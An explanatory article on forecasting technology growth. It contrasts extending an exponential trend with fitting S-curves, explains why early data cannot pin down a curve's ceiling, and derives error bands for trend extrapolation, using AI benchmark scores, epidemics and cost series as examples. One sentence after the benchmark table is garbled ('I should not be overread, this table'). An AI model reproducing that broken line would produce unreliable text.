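# Extending a growth trend or predicting its slowdown in technology forecasting

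## Exponential growth, S-curves and two ways to forecast them

Technology forecasting means estimating how capable, cheap or widely used a technology will be at a later date. Many technologies have improved by a roughly constant percentage a year for long stretches, and forecasters often start from such a trend. They can assume that the recent growth rate will continue, or they can predict a slowdown, since no growth of this kind lasts forever. Predicting a slowdown requires estimating when it will begin and at what level growth will stop. The two forecasts can easily differ by a factor of ten a decade ahead.

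### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. If it starts at 1 and grows by 100% a year, the series runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. The amount added rises each year, but growth as a share of the current level, called the *relative growth rate*, stays constant. The *doubling time* is also constant, so going from 32 to 64 takes one year, just as going from 1 to 2 does. For modest rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so something that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

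In continuous time the same idea is the equation

y′ = k·y

where y is the quantity, y′ is the speed at which it is rising at a given moment, and k is the relative growth rate. The doubling time is 0.69/k, 0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2. For the series above k is therefore 0.69 per year and not 1, because the growth compounds within the year.

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts, so the series above looks almost flat for a few years and shoots up at the end. Exponential growth has no point at which it takes off, and the "knee" that readers tend to see moves to the right when the same series is redrawn out to year 20. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as tall as the gap between 10 and 100. Every doubling lifts the series by the same distance, and exponential growth becomes a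 straight line whose slope is the relative growth rate. Forecasters favour this scale because they can extend a straight line with a ruler and because a change in the growth rate appears as a change of slope.

### The logistic curve

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster at first, then more slowly, and levels off at a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s and 1840s as a model of population growth. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a paper on the use of such curves in forecasting, give its equation as

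y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L)

The first part, k·y, is the exponential growth of the previous equation. The bracket damps that growth and equals the share of the ceiling L that is still unused. When y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential, so k is the relative growth rate at the start. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. A third number places the curve in time. It can be the starting level or, equivalently, the date of the inflection point, when the quantity increases most per period.

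Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, uses an epidemic to explain the damping term in a separate essay, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021). Suppose everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the population. Early on, nearly all of an infected person's friends can still catch the disease. Once half the population has caught it, only half of those friends can, so each infected person passes it on at half the original rate.

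Dividing the logistic equation by y gives the relative growth rate, k·(1 − y/L). This rate is 10% below k when y is at 10% of the ceiling L, 50% below at half the ceiling, and 90% below at 90% of the ceiling. Absolute growth is y multiplied by this rate. Because y rises while the rate falls, absolute growth peaks at exactly half the ceiling, the inflection point of the logistic curve.

The table shows the doubling series next to a logistic curve with the same starting level and k, but a ceiling of 100.

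| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic: added since last year | Logistic: growth since last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 93% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 10.5 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 14.8 | 61% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 17.1 | 44% |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 15.7 | 28% |
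| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 11.7 | 16% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 7.4 | 9% |

A forecaster who counts the units added each year will report acceleration until well into the seventh year, when the curve passes 50, while one who looks at percentage growth will report a slowdown from the start. Both are right, because they measure growth differently. An ordinary chart of the logistic column is S-shaped and turns at the inflection point. On a logarithmic chart, the line has no inflection point. It starts out nearly straight and bends downward throughout, because its slope is k·(1 − y/L), which falls as y rises.

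*Slowdown* should therefore mean a lasting fall in the relative growth rate, which can begin long before the inflection point. Counted in doublings, the inflection point comes very late in a trend. It falls at half the ceiling, where only one doubling remains, and the quantity never quite completes it. A technology that starts at about a thousandth of its ceiling has ten doublings ahead of it, and nine of them come before the inflection point, which an ordinary chart shows as the middle of the curve.

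The logistic curve is symmetric about its inflection point, but other S-curves need not be. *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth* (2024) presents the Gompertz curve for tumour growth. In this curve, the relative growth rate decays exponentially with time, and the inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling. Frank Bass published the Bass curve in 1969 to describe sales of new consumer durables. It divides buyers into innovators, who buy independently, and imitators, who buy because others have.

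### What the forecaster plots

Whether a trend levels off depends partly on the quantity being measured. For example, researchers mostly measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by the percentage a system gets right. Because that percentage cannot pass 100, scores have to flatten however fast the systems improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this flattening part of a statistical model. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between a capability C, which belongs to the AI model, and a difficulty D, which belongs to the benchmark:

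score = σ(α·(C − D))

Here σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, or 100%, and α sets how steeply the score climbs. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The equation doesn't include dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading systems rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year.

They then compared C with the *time horizon*, a measure from the AI research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It has no built-in maximum. The logarithm of the time horizon rose nearly linearly with C (R² = 0.85), and an increase of 0.55 in C corresponded to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

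Those two figures make it easy to follow the same steady progress on three scales at once. The next table uses an invented benchmark, with α set to 4 and a difficulty that the leading systems match in year 2.

| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Benchmark score | Time horizon, as a multiple of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | −0.55 | 10% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 58 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 90% | 440 |
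| 4 | 1.10 | 99% | 3,350 |

The pace of progress stays the same from year 0 to year 4, but the score levels off because the test has a maximum. Someone who plots only the score will see a complete S-curve and may conclude in year 4 that AI has stopped improving.

I should not be overread, this table, so some care is in order.

Capability follows a straight line partly because of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. They assumed a logistic link between capability and score, and a different link would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. They also represented each AI model's abilities with a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Neither choice changes the fact that any score with a maximum must flatten as systems approach it.

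Scores on real benchmarks do flatten in this way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted growth curves to record scores over time, using data up to December 2025. A logistic curve fit best for both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (ceiling 94%), and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (ceiling 92%). Ceilings a little under 100% are plausible because faulty questions put full marks out of reach. But the best fit for HumanEval, a programming test, was a Gompertz curve with an impossible ceiling of 104%, so a fitted ceiling isn't necessarily a real limit.

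The effect can appear in a single set of results, with no passage of time. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. By contest score, the top ten AI models fell into three statistically distinct groups, though with so few contests only two are secure. Dong and colleagues then reduced every run to a pass or a fail, with the median human contestant as the bar. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten merged into one group, even though just under half of all runs had beaten that human. Raising the bar to the contest winner did not solve the problem, because 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every problem.

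An open-ended score is not always better than a capped one. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grading still separated the leading models, while the open-ended score made them harder to tell apart. Dong and colleagues show only that when results are close to the maximum of a capped score, the scoring may be what makes progress appear to level off.

Measures without a built-in cap can also level off because of outside limits. For example, the number of people who have caught a disease cannot exceed the population. Costs cannot fall below zero, but a cost that halves every two years never reaches zero, so its line on a logarithmic scale can fall indefinitely. If the line flattens, the cause is something outside the measure, such as the price of materials.

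### Two methods

*Local extrapolation* extends the recent relative growth rate over a limited lead time (how far ahead the forecast reaches) and predicts nothing beyond it. Ho and colleagues used it to extend their capability trend by three years, to October 2028. At 0.55 units a year, this adds 1.65 units, about three times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its GPT-5. They called the forecast naive and noted that capabilities could fall below it if the computing power used for training grows more slowly, or exceed it if AI systems speed up AI research. They also noted that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities, probably because reasoning models, a new type of system, arrived just then.

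The alternative to extending the trend is to forecast the slowdown by estimating the ceiling, the date when the curve will bend, or both. A forecaster can make these estimates by fitting an S-curve to past data, which tends to fail when only early data are available, or by using outside knowledge, such as the size of a population or a physical limit.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that exponential growth eventually ends. Even Scott Alexander, whose essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) attacks the habit of answering AI forecasts with S-curves, grants that every such process meets a limit. The disagreement is over whether a forecast should specify when growth will reach its limit.

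Those who think a growth model should include an end to growth argue that the forecaster knows growth will stop and shouldn't leave that out. People invest as if the rising line will continue, and they lose money when it doesn't, even if the forecaster made no claim about when growth would stop. Stating a ceiling, even a poor one, gives others an assumption they can challenge.

The opposing argument is that a forecaster with no evidence about the ceiling has to invent one, which can make the forecast worse in the near term as well as the long term. Similarly, a surveyor laying out a field treats the ground as flat, and adding the wrong curvature would not improve the map. The comparison is only partly fair, because the surveyor knows the size of the Earth and can work out at what distance flatness becomes a bad assumption. Someone extending a growth trend often doesn't know how far ahead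 it can reasonably be extended.

Exponential growth also approaches even a very high ceiling quickly. In the first table, the inflection point comes after about 6.6 years. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000, delays it by only ten years, to about 16.6, because ten doublings are enough to multiply a quantity by a thousand. A rough estimate of the ceiling can therefore place the inflection point to within a few doublings, provided that growth stays close to exponential until then. Without such an estimate, the lead time determines how much the choice between an exponential and a logistic forecast matters. In the first table, the exponential forecast is 7% above the logistic one after three years and eleven times as high after ten.

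## Why early data do not show where a curve will bend

Early in a growth trend, logistic curves with very different ceilings pass close to the same data points. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the data so far and reads off its ceiling therefore learns little about where growth will stop, even if the curve fits well.

### Two ceilings, almost the same early data

Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and follow logistic curves with k = 0.5 a year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

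| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 129 | 2.16 |
| 12 | 80.3 | 288 | 3.58 |
| 14 | 91.7 | 523 | 5.71 |

In year 4 the technology with the higher ceiling is less than 6% ahead. By year 14 it has reached 523, while the other has reached 92. Someone forecasting in year 4 would have to infer that later difference from the early lead, which may be entirely measurement error if each measurement can easily be 5% too high or too low.

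Even this assumes that the forecaster knows k, when in practice they have to estimate it from the same data. A slightly different k almost eliminates the gap between the curves. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and k = 0.486 also reaches 6.9 in year 4, and until then it stays within 1.3% of the curve with a ceiling of 100. By year 14 it has reached 474. With 5% measurement errors, a forecaster would need dozens of independent measurements in each of the first four years to tell the two curves apart.

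The gap is so small because damping has barely begun. Over the first four years the relative growth rate, k·(1 − y/L), falls from 0.495 to 0.465 under the lower ceiling and from 0.4995 to 0.496 under the higher one. To tell the ceilings apart, a forecaster must detect whether the growth rate has dropped by 0.03 or by almost nothing. But each year's growth rate is calculated from two measurements, and if each measurement is uncertain by 5%, the rate is uncertain by about 0.07.

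The formula for the curve leads to the same conclusion. With t₀ as the date of the inflection point, the logistic curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

and long before t₀ this is almost equal to

y ≈ L·e^(k(t − t₀))

Early in the curve, the ceiling L and the inflection point t₀ matter only in combination. If the ceiling doubles and the inflection point moves later by one doubling time, the early curve stays practically the same. Sandberg and colleagues calculated the fitting error for many pairs of L and t₀ on simulated data. At first, a vast range of pairs fitted about equally well. With more data, the good fits narrowed to a long, thin band of pairs, and a single pair became clearly best only later.

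*Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) discusses an animation of the problem that the engineer Constance Crozier published in April 2020, when many people were fitting S-curves to COVID-19 cases. She took points from a known S-curve, added random errors and refitted the curve each time a new point arrived. The forecasts were far off during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle section. They settled on the right curve only once the points began to level off. This was an easy case because Crozier knew her data came from an S-curve.

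In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook (2025) ran a similar experiment on a curve with a ceiling of 1, using 16 points with random errors of about 0.05 in each trial. The fitting software failed to find an answer when the points covered only the early part of the curve, up to 12% of the ceiling, and failed again when they extended to the inflection point. When the points extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. At 95%, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18.

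Cook's errors had the same absolute size along the whole curve, so they were large relative to the early values. An error of 0.05 is several times the height of the curve at its left end. More early data would not have removed the difficulty. A reader who replied to Cook's post ran a version with 10,000 observations from only the early part of the curve. The growth rate came out between 0.91 and 1.01, close to its true value of 1, but the ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly determined.

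### What the data can determine in principle

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if unlimited data would reveal the true values of its parameters. A logistic curve is identifiable even when all the data are early, because it has three parameters and three exact measurements are enough to calculate them. In practice, though, tiny errors in early measurements cause huge errors in the estimated ceiling.

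Data from different stages of growth help pin down different parameters. Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation by Aidan Daly and co-workers showing that early values on an S-curve are sensitive to the growth rate, k, and hardly at all to the ceiling, L. After the inflection point, the pattern reverses. The two technologies in the table show this pattern. For the technology with a ceiling of 100, raising k by 3%, from 0.5 to 0.515, increases the value in year 4 from 6.9 to 7.3. Raising the ceiling tenfold instead, to 1,000, has the same effect. In year 14, the change in k increases the value only from 92 to 93, while the change in the ceiling increases it to 523.

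The logistic curve is also only one of many S-curves. Sandberg and colleagues write the general case as

y′ = k·H(y)·y

where H(y) is a damping function that equals 1 when y is near zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic curve H is the straight line 1 − y/L, so damping begins at once and grows in proportion to y. Real limits need not work like that. Sandberg and colleagues consider the alternative

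H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

which means the smaller of the two values in the brackets. Below half the ceiling H is exactly 1, so growth is exactly exponential. At half the ceiling damping sets in, and absolute growth begins to fall from that moment.

If the two technologies in the table followed this rule, their values would be identical until year 7.8, when the one with the lower ceiling reaches 50. By year 14, their values would be just under 100 and about 830. A forecaster could not distinguish them with any number of perfect measurements from the first seven years, because the ceiling does not affect the values in those years. A logistic curve fitted to such data would show no damping and give an extremely high ceiling, even if the inflection point were only weeks away.

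Some limits have no effect until growth reaches them. A firm can double its output every year until its factory is full, and you can't tell the factory's size from its sales figures up to that point. A damping function with a sudden corner can represent this kind of limit, though it may look contrived and Sandberg and colleagues call it a crude approximation.

Early data can hide gradual damping in the same way if later growth involves different people. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group (10%) and a large group (90%). In one, 80% of the large group was immune. In the other, none of the large group was, but its infected members took ten days to become infectious. The case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged widely. The researchers see the same risk for new products, because early sales come from enthusiasts and the ceiling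 depends mostly on everyone else.

A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the curve is logistic. The software will then estimate a ceiling, but much of what this estimate seems to show comes from the assumption, which ties the ceiling to the first slight fall in the growth rate. Sandberg and colleagues call the result spurious certainty.

Trying several curves and keeping the one that fits best does not reliably show where growth will slow. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. They then tested model selection on simulated data, where they knew which process had generated each series. Identifying a class of plausible models was easier than identifying the best one, and how well a model fitted past data was a poor guide to which to choose.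 They therefore combined forecasts from several models.

The choice of curve matters even if a forecaster knows that the inflection point is today. If the current level is 50, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 100, while a Gompertz curve implies 136 because its inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for a particular ceiling, whether the data are product sales or METR's time horizons.

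### Why fitted curves tend to bend near the present

Logistic curves fitted to early data tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves at successive dates to a simulated epidemic whose inflection point came around day 20. Until then, each fit put the inflection point close to the day of the forecast. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so these fits also put the ceiling at about twice the level on that day.

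One likely cause is that the fit responds differently to low and high errors. A logistic curve can fit a few low final measurements by bending immediately, but if those measurements happen to be high, it becomes almost exponential, with an implausibly high ceiling. The forecaster will probably dismiss the high ceiling as a software failure and publish the forecast with the early bend.

Theodore Modis, a consultant who estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, reports the same bias from experience in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He writes that fitting programs generally place the ceiling too low, and that larger errors in the data make this worse. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was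 18% too low ten years later. Modis attributes this to bad luck and says the miss was within the expected error. One miss of that size is weak evidence of a remaining bias, though it was in the direction he had tried to correct.

Logistic curves fitted to the population of the United States show how far a fitted ceiling can move. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed published a curve fitted to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) revisited it in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, when a new count was available. Seattle Central College's *About United States Population, 1790-1940* gives the ceiling of their 1940 fit as about 180 million.

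By 1940, Pearl and his co-authors had 150 years of U.S. population data that followed a logistic curve well, but they declined to forecast even the 1950 population. The population was 132 million in 1940. According to Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, it had reached 179 million by 1960 and 203 million by 1970, and a similar curve fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million.

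Sandberg and colleagues find the same pattern in forecasts of peak oil, the date when world oil production will begin to fall. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected a global peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted that the peak was near, while production continued to rise. Not all of these forecasters fitted an S-curve directly, so curve fitting does not explain all of the errors. For COVID-19, a paper published in July 2020 predicted a peak that October and a total of about 14 million infections worldwide. The actual number was at least ten times as high, partly because of later waves that the model did not include.

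In marketing, fitted ceilings can be even lower. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined studies that used the Bass curve and similar models to estimate how many people would eventually adopt a product. The estimate was often close to the number who had already adopted it by the end of the data, which implied that growth was nearly over no matter when the data ended.

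Early estimates of a curve's ceiling can be too high as well as too low. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, fitted the Bass model to simulated data from a more flexible model and to 12 real adoption series. For series with a longer right tail than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell as they added later data, so the early estimates had been too high. In other series it rose. The direction of the error depends on how the true curve differs from the fitted one, which the forecaster doesn't yet know.

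For this reason, Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound only if damping grows at least in proportion to the level. If damping is strong from the start, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound.

They also tested whether knowing k would help. Their true curve had k = 1 and a ceiling of 1. They took five measurements before the inflection point, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of possible values and uses the data to update how probable each one is. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 with k unknown and 1.04 with k fixed at its true value.

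These averages make forecasting look easier than it is. Random errors largely cancel over 500 repetitions, but a real forecaster has only one history, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger. The starting assumptions also helped, because they treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so someone who ignored the data would have estimated exactly 1, the right answer.

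The reported standard deviations were 0.14 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. If they describe the spread between trials, the typical error of a single estimate was about the same in both cases, at 0.18 and 0.19. Knowing k removed most of the downward bias but did not make an individual forecast more accurate.

### A bend that may not lead to a ceiling

The examples so far concern where growth will level off, assuming that it does. But the growth rate can also fall to a lower value and stay there, so that growth continues exponentially at a slower pace. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, studied this possibility with data from the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain.

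In their model, healthy people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. At the start, each infected person infects R₀ others on average. As confinement takes effect, that number falls towards

R₀·p / (p + q)

If the average number of people each infected person infects falls below 1, infections peak and decline. If it falls but stays above 1, infections keep growing exponentially, only more slowly, until few people are left to infect. The curve bends downward in both cases, so the bend alone does not show whether a peak is near.

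Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past data well, but its plausible forecasts included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. They estimated a 26% chance that confinement would bring a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the outcome depended on a decision that the earlier data could not reflect.

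Poor data could have explained the wide range, so Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free data generated by the model. They chose values of p and q for which confinement never produces a peak. The growth rate of infections still drops from about 0.40 a day to 0.02, and the doubling time lengthens from less than two days to about a month, so anyone watching the case counts would see a sharp slowdown.

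Forecasts based on the growing phase still varied widely. The fit gave confinement a 3% chance of success, which largely settled whether a peak would come but left the number of people infected at later dates uncertain. The fitting method allowed for errors in the data, as a fit to real figures must, and small differences in the estimated parameters grew exponentially in the forecast. Adding more data did not always narrow the range of forecasts. Even with real data from three weeks after the peak, the estimated date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

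Early data do not show where an epidemic curve will bend, and the same is true of technology growth curves. Logistic and Gompertz curves must level off, so a forecaster who fits one to slowing growth has assumed, before looking at the data, that growth will not continue exponentially at a slower rate.

### When fitting an S-curve works

S-curve fits are more accurate when the data cover more of the curve. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure the size of the errors. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis later put the confidence for the same case at 95%. An error of 20% is small enough for many purposes, and far smaller than the tenfold uncertainty in the two-technology example.

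Other rules of thumb require different amounts of data. A COVID-19 paper that Sandberg and colleagues discuss set the threshold at a third of the ceiling, but its estimates of the ceiling turned out much too low. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* mentions a rule from drug research that a fit is unreliable unless the data reach 95% of a drug's maximum effect. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in data quality and in how much error is acceptable in each field.

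All these rules express the threshold as a share of the ceiling, which is the number the forecaster is trying to find. A forecaster whose fitted ceiling is a fifth of the true one will believe that the curve is half complete when it is only a tenth complete. Debecker and Modis's result also applies only to data that follow a logistic curve.

S-curve fits can settle quickly once the inflection point has clearly passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of Toronto's 2003 SARS epidemic, refitted an S-curve every two days during the second wave, which reached its turning point on 24 May.

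| Data up to | Estimated total cases | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244–261 |
| 2 June | 250 | 246–253 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 |

By the end of May, a week after the turning point, the estimate was within 2% of its final value. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that the turning point became recognisable only at about that time. The fit was therefore most useful after much of the growth was over, though it would still have helped hospitals plan for the remaining cases.

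Even with data up to the inflection point, a forecaster must assume something about the rest of the curve to predict its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew example S-curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5 and then approach different ceilings, from about 0.67 to 1. Forecasters can double the level at the inflection point to get the ceiling only if they have reason to think the curve is symmetric.

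Early data are much more useful if the forecaster knows the ceiling from another source, such as physics or the size of a market. For the technology with a ceiling of 100, a forecaster in year 4 who knows the ceiling and has estimated k to within 3% can place the inflection point of a logistic curve between years 8.9 and 9.5. If damping instead begins abruptly at half the ceiling, the inflection point comes around year 7.8, so not knowing the shape of the damping adds an uncertainty of a year or two. If the forecaster doesn't know the ceiling, the inflection point could come in year 9, in year 14 or much later.

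Outside knowledge of when the turning point will come can help in a similar way. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic in Brazil, found that estimates of the total number of cases did not settle until the data extended slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika decline sharply in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. When the researchers fixed the turning point at an assumed date, the estimated total settled as they added data, and it was closer to the final estimate when the assumed date was closer to the true one.

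Similar growth processes that have already finished are another source of information, and forecasters of new products rely on them heavily. In the Bass model, the chance that a remaining customer buys in a given period is p + q·F, where p measures independent buying, q measures imitation and F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product. Sales peak at time

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

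after launch. The size of the market does not appear in this formula, so a forecaster can take p and q from comparable earlier products and estimate the peak date before the new product has sold at all. If earlier products had p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, the peak comes after 6.2 years. With q as low as 0.25 or as high as 0.50, it comes after 7.6 or 5.3 years. The forecaster can estimate the size of the market separately, from a survey or a count of potential customers, and adjust all three numbers as sales come in.

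This is safer than estimating everything from the new product's own early sales. An article in Communications of the ACM is more optimistic and presents the Bass model as a way for managers to estimate market size and the date of peak sales from initial adoption data. Its example is a curve fitted to Tesla's car sales from 2008 to 2020, but it does not test the curve on later sales. The low ceilings that Van den Bulte and Lilien found are also a reason to distrust a market size estimated this way.

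A forecaster who borrows p and q from earlier products has to decide which products are comparable, and may choose badly. If p were 0.003 instead of 0.03, sales would peak after 12.6 years instead of 6.2. That error would show up in the first sales, which depend almost entirely on p and the size of the market. An error in q takes longer to notice, because imitation has little effect until many people own the product.

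## How local extrapolation works and how its errors grow

Local extrapolation doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling, but its forecasts still have errors. Researchers have measured the size of these errors for dozens of technologies, so a forecaster can attach an error band that widens with the lead time.

### The method step by step

Suppose the cost of a product fell from $100 to $36.80 in ten years, and a forecaster has the 11 yearly costs from first to last, which give ten yearly changes.

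1. Take the natural logarithm of each cost. The first is 4.605 and the last is 3.605.
2. Average the yearly changes in the logarithm. Forecasters call this average the *drift*. Here it is −0.10 a year, a fall of about 9.5% a year.
3. Start from the latest logarithm, add the drift multiplied by the lead time, and convert back. Five years ahead this gives 3.105, or about $22. Twenty years ahead it gives 1.605, or about $5.
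4. Measure how much the yearly changes scatter around the drift. Their standard deviation, K, is the typical size of a yearly shock and sets the width of the error band.

The drift depends only on the first and last values, because adding up the changes cancels out the values in between. Those intermediate values affect only K.

Many forecasters replace the second and third steps with a regression, which fits a straight line through all the logarithms and extends it. The underlying model is

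y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

where y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the yearly trend and e_t is that year's deviation from the line. A deviation in one year has no effect on the next. If a shortage of raw materials pushes the cost 30% above the line this year, the forecast for next year is back on the line.

The steps above rest on a different model, the *random walk with drift*:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

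Each year now starts from where the last one ended, so the shock n_t stays in the series permanently. After the shortage, the forecaster expects the cost to fall at its usual rate from the new, higher level.

Real series contain both temporary disturbances, such as measurement errors, and lasting ones, such as savings from a better production process. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short lead times. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, preferred regression, partly because its errors were more stable. But because the cost of home solar electricity had recently risen above the long-term line, their forecast for the very next year was far below the last observed cost. A forecaster who doesn't expect a recent rise to reverse at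 once should start from the latest value.

The two models also give very different error bands. If the deviations from a regression line have a standard deviation of 0.15, the textbook formula for 11 yearly points gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5 for a forecast 20 years ahead. If yearly shocks of the same size accumulate instead, the typical error is a factor of 3.2.

### The error formula

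That second figure comes from a short derivation, which assumes that the yearly shocks are independent of one another. Write τ for the lead time, m for the number of past changes used and μ̂ for the estimated drift. The true value τ years ahead is y_t + μτ plus the sum of τ future shocks, and the forecast is y_t + μ̂τ. The error is the difference:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of τ future shocks)

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum of future shocks has variance K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. The error in the drift counts once for every year of lead time, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ². This part therefore contributes K²τ²/m. Future shocks are independent of the past ones that distorted the drift, so the two parts add:

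error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies the formula with K = 0.15 and m = 10. The errors are in logarithms, so each converts to a factor by which the true value may be higher or lower than the forecast.

| Lead time | Share of variance due to the misjudged drift | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.4 |
| 5 years | 33% | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.3 |
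| 10 years | 50% | factor of 2.0 | factor of 3.8 |
| 20 years | 67% | factor of 3.2 | factor of 10 |

If the shocks follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation. For the invented product, that range is $15 to $34 after five years and $1.60 to $16 after 20 years.

At short lead times, most of the error comes from future shocks, and the error grows with the square root of the lead time. Once the lead time exceeds the number of past changes, most of the error comes from misjudging the drift, and the error in logarithms grows almost in proportion to the lead time. A longer history reduces only the drift error. Even with unlimited past data, the 20-year error in this example would be a factor of 2.0.

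The forecaster also has to estimate K, and an estimate based on only a few changes can be too low. Farmer and Lafond derive a correction factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) for the squared error divided by the estimated K², where m is the number of changes. The factor is 1.29 with ten changes and 2 with five.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past costs. They started with 66 series, most of them from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The remaining 53 covered milk, beer, plastics, solar panels, transistors and DNA sequencing, among others.

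For each technology, they started from a past year, estimated the drift and K from only the five most recent changes up to that year, and forecast every later year in the series. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. To pool the results, they divided each error by the technology's own estimated K, so that a miss on memory chips and a miss on milk count equally if each is equally large for its product.

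The average squared error grew with the lead time much as the formula predicts, but it was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, perhaps partly because many of the figures are averages over a year. They represent this with

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + v_t + θ·v_{t−1}

so that a share θ of last year's shock carries over into this year's change. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones across all 20 lead times, apart from a small shortfall in the first two years that chance could explain. In the example above, this correction raises the five-year error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, and the 20-year error from 3.2 to 4.7.

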